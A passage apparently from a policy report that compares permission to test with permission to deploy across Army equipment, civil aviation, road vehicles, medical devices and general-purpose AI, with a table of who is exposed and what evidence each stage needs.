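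A sound decision to release a model doesn't show that a product built on it is safe. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model from the agent, which adds memory and tools, and from the deployed system, which adds other agents and human operators. Adler and Klaes divide safety claims for industrial machines similarly. A component supplier makes claims about the component, a manufacturer about the machine's intended use, and an operating company about its own use. If the Army built a planning agent on a commercial model, the AI company could supply evidence about the model, but the Army would still have to certify the agent for its own units.

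The table compares the permissions in each field with the Army's.

| Field | Permission to test concludes | Permission to deploy concludes | Who is exposed | Evidence needed for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army equipment | One event can go ahead safely within stated limits | The equipment is safe, suitable and supportable | First a few briefed soldiers, later whole units and people near them | How the AI, users and maintenance perform in real conditions |
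| Civil aviation | An experimental aircraft can fly for a stated purpose within its operating limitations | The design meets the standards, and each aircraft matches it | First mainly the test crew, later passengers and people below | Compliance with every applicable standard, including rigorous software development |
| Road vehicles in California | The vehicle can test on public roads, first with a driver and then without | The public can use the vehicle within its approved conditions | Other road users throughout, with many more of them after deployment | Driverless miles, and a safety case for wider use |
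| Medical devices | The expected benefits and knowledge justify the risks to participants | The device is safe and effective for its intended use, or substantially equivalent to an existing one | First mainly patients who have consented, later any patient who receives the device | Clinical results, or a comparison with the existing device |
| General-purpose AI | The company can train and test the model without unacceptable harm, even if it behaves badly | The risks of release to the chosen users are acceptable | First staff, and outsiders if containment fails, later users and anyone their use affects | Dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse, and behaviour in real tasks |
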